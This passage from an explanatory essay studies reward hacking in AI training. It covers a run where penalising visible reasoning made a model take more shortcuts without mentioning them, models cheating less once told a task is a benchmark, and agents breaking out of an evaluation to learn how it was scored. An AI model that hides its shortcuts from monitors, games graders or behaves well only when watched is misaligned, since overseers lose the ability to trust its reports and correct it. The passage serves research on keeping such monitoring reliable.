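The two assessments are compatible. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, so their agents had something like a reliable $Q$ to optimise against. They contrast these failures with harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Their method carried over to larger models, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to reuse a training method on each new generation. This is weaker evidence about a single model that gains abilities after its safety training, because it doesn't show that a particular model's restraint carries over.

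### Penalising the tampering that shows

In most real tasks, developers have to infer $Q$ from signs such as the agent's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning. The model became less likely to discuss shortcuts, but no less likely to take them.

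*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to exploiting rewards became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that usually indicate an exploit became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the process giving the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

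As a rough estimate, suppose the features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and left out about 46, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

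The toy problem can be used to illustrate why a penalty like this may go wrong. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.80 and a shortcut 0.95, and a monitor subtracts 0.50 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. A model that mentions the shortcut then earns 0.45, less than it would for honest work, but one that takes the shortcut without mentioning it still earns 0.95, so training favours silence. The penalty would favour honest work only if the model had to write about a shortcut to take it.

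The apple-collecting agents learned to evade a tampering detector under the same kind of pressure. In both cases, developers trained against a sign of tampering, and the sign became less reliable. Developers can avoid this by using the sign to find and repair flawed tasks and leaving it out of the reward. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

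However, the reasoning may not stay informative even if developers leave it alone. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If this continues, developers will have to rely more on the networks' internal activity, but the probes described earlier have had mixed success there. Training directly against a probe could also teach a network to avoid what the probe detects.

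### Restraint that depends on who is watching

The newest models seem to cheat less in tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In a small study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of attempts at tasks designed to elicit shortcuts, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

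The improvement was smaller than it looked. In one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 still cheated, peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a temptation. In peralice's judgement, it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and has mainly become better at recognising bait. The study took a couple of days, and peralice calls all of it tentative.

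If that judgement is right, Fable 5.2 partly resembles the robot that avoids whatever $Q$ will mark. Højmark and colleagues' late o3 checkpoint also behaved honestly when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. An agent can even try to find out what its grader rewards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that broke out of an OpenAI evaluation acted mainly to learn how it was scored.

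This makes the second phase of Arbital's scheme harder to run on a capable agent. If the agent can work out that someone is still checking after $Q$ is switched off, it might decline the new fakes for that reason alone. The experimenter would need tasks that look like ordinary work and contain flaws that don't look like bait. They would also need to record the true outcome privately, without ever letting it affect the reward. For the sandwich robot, that could mean quietly cutting open some sandwiches after the rating is in, on days when the robot has no reason to expect it.
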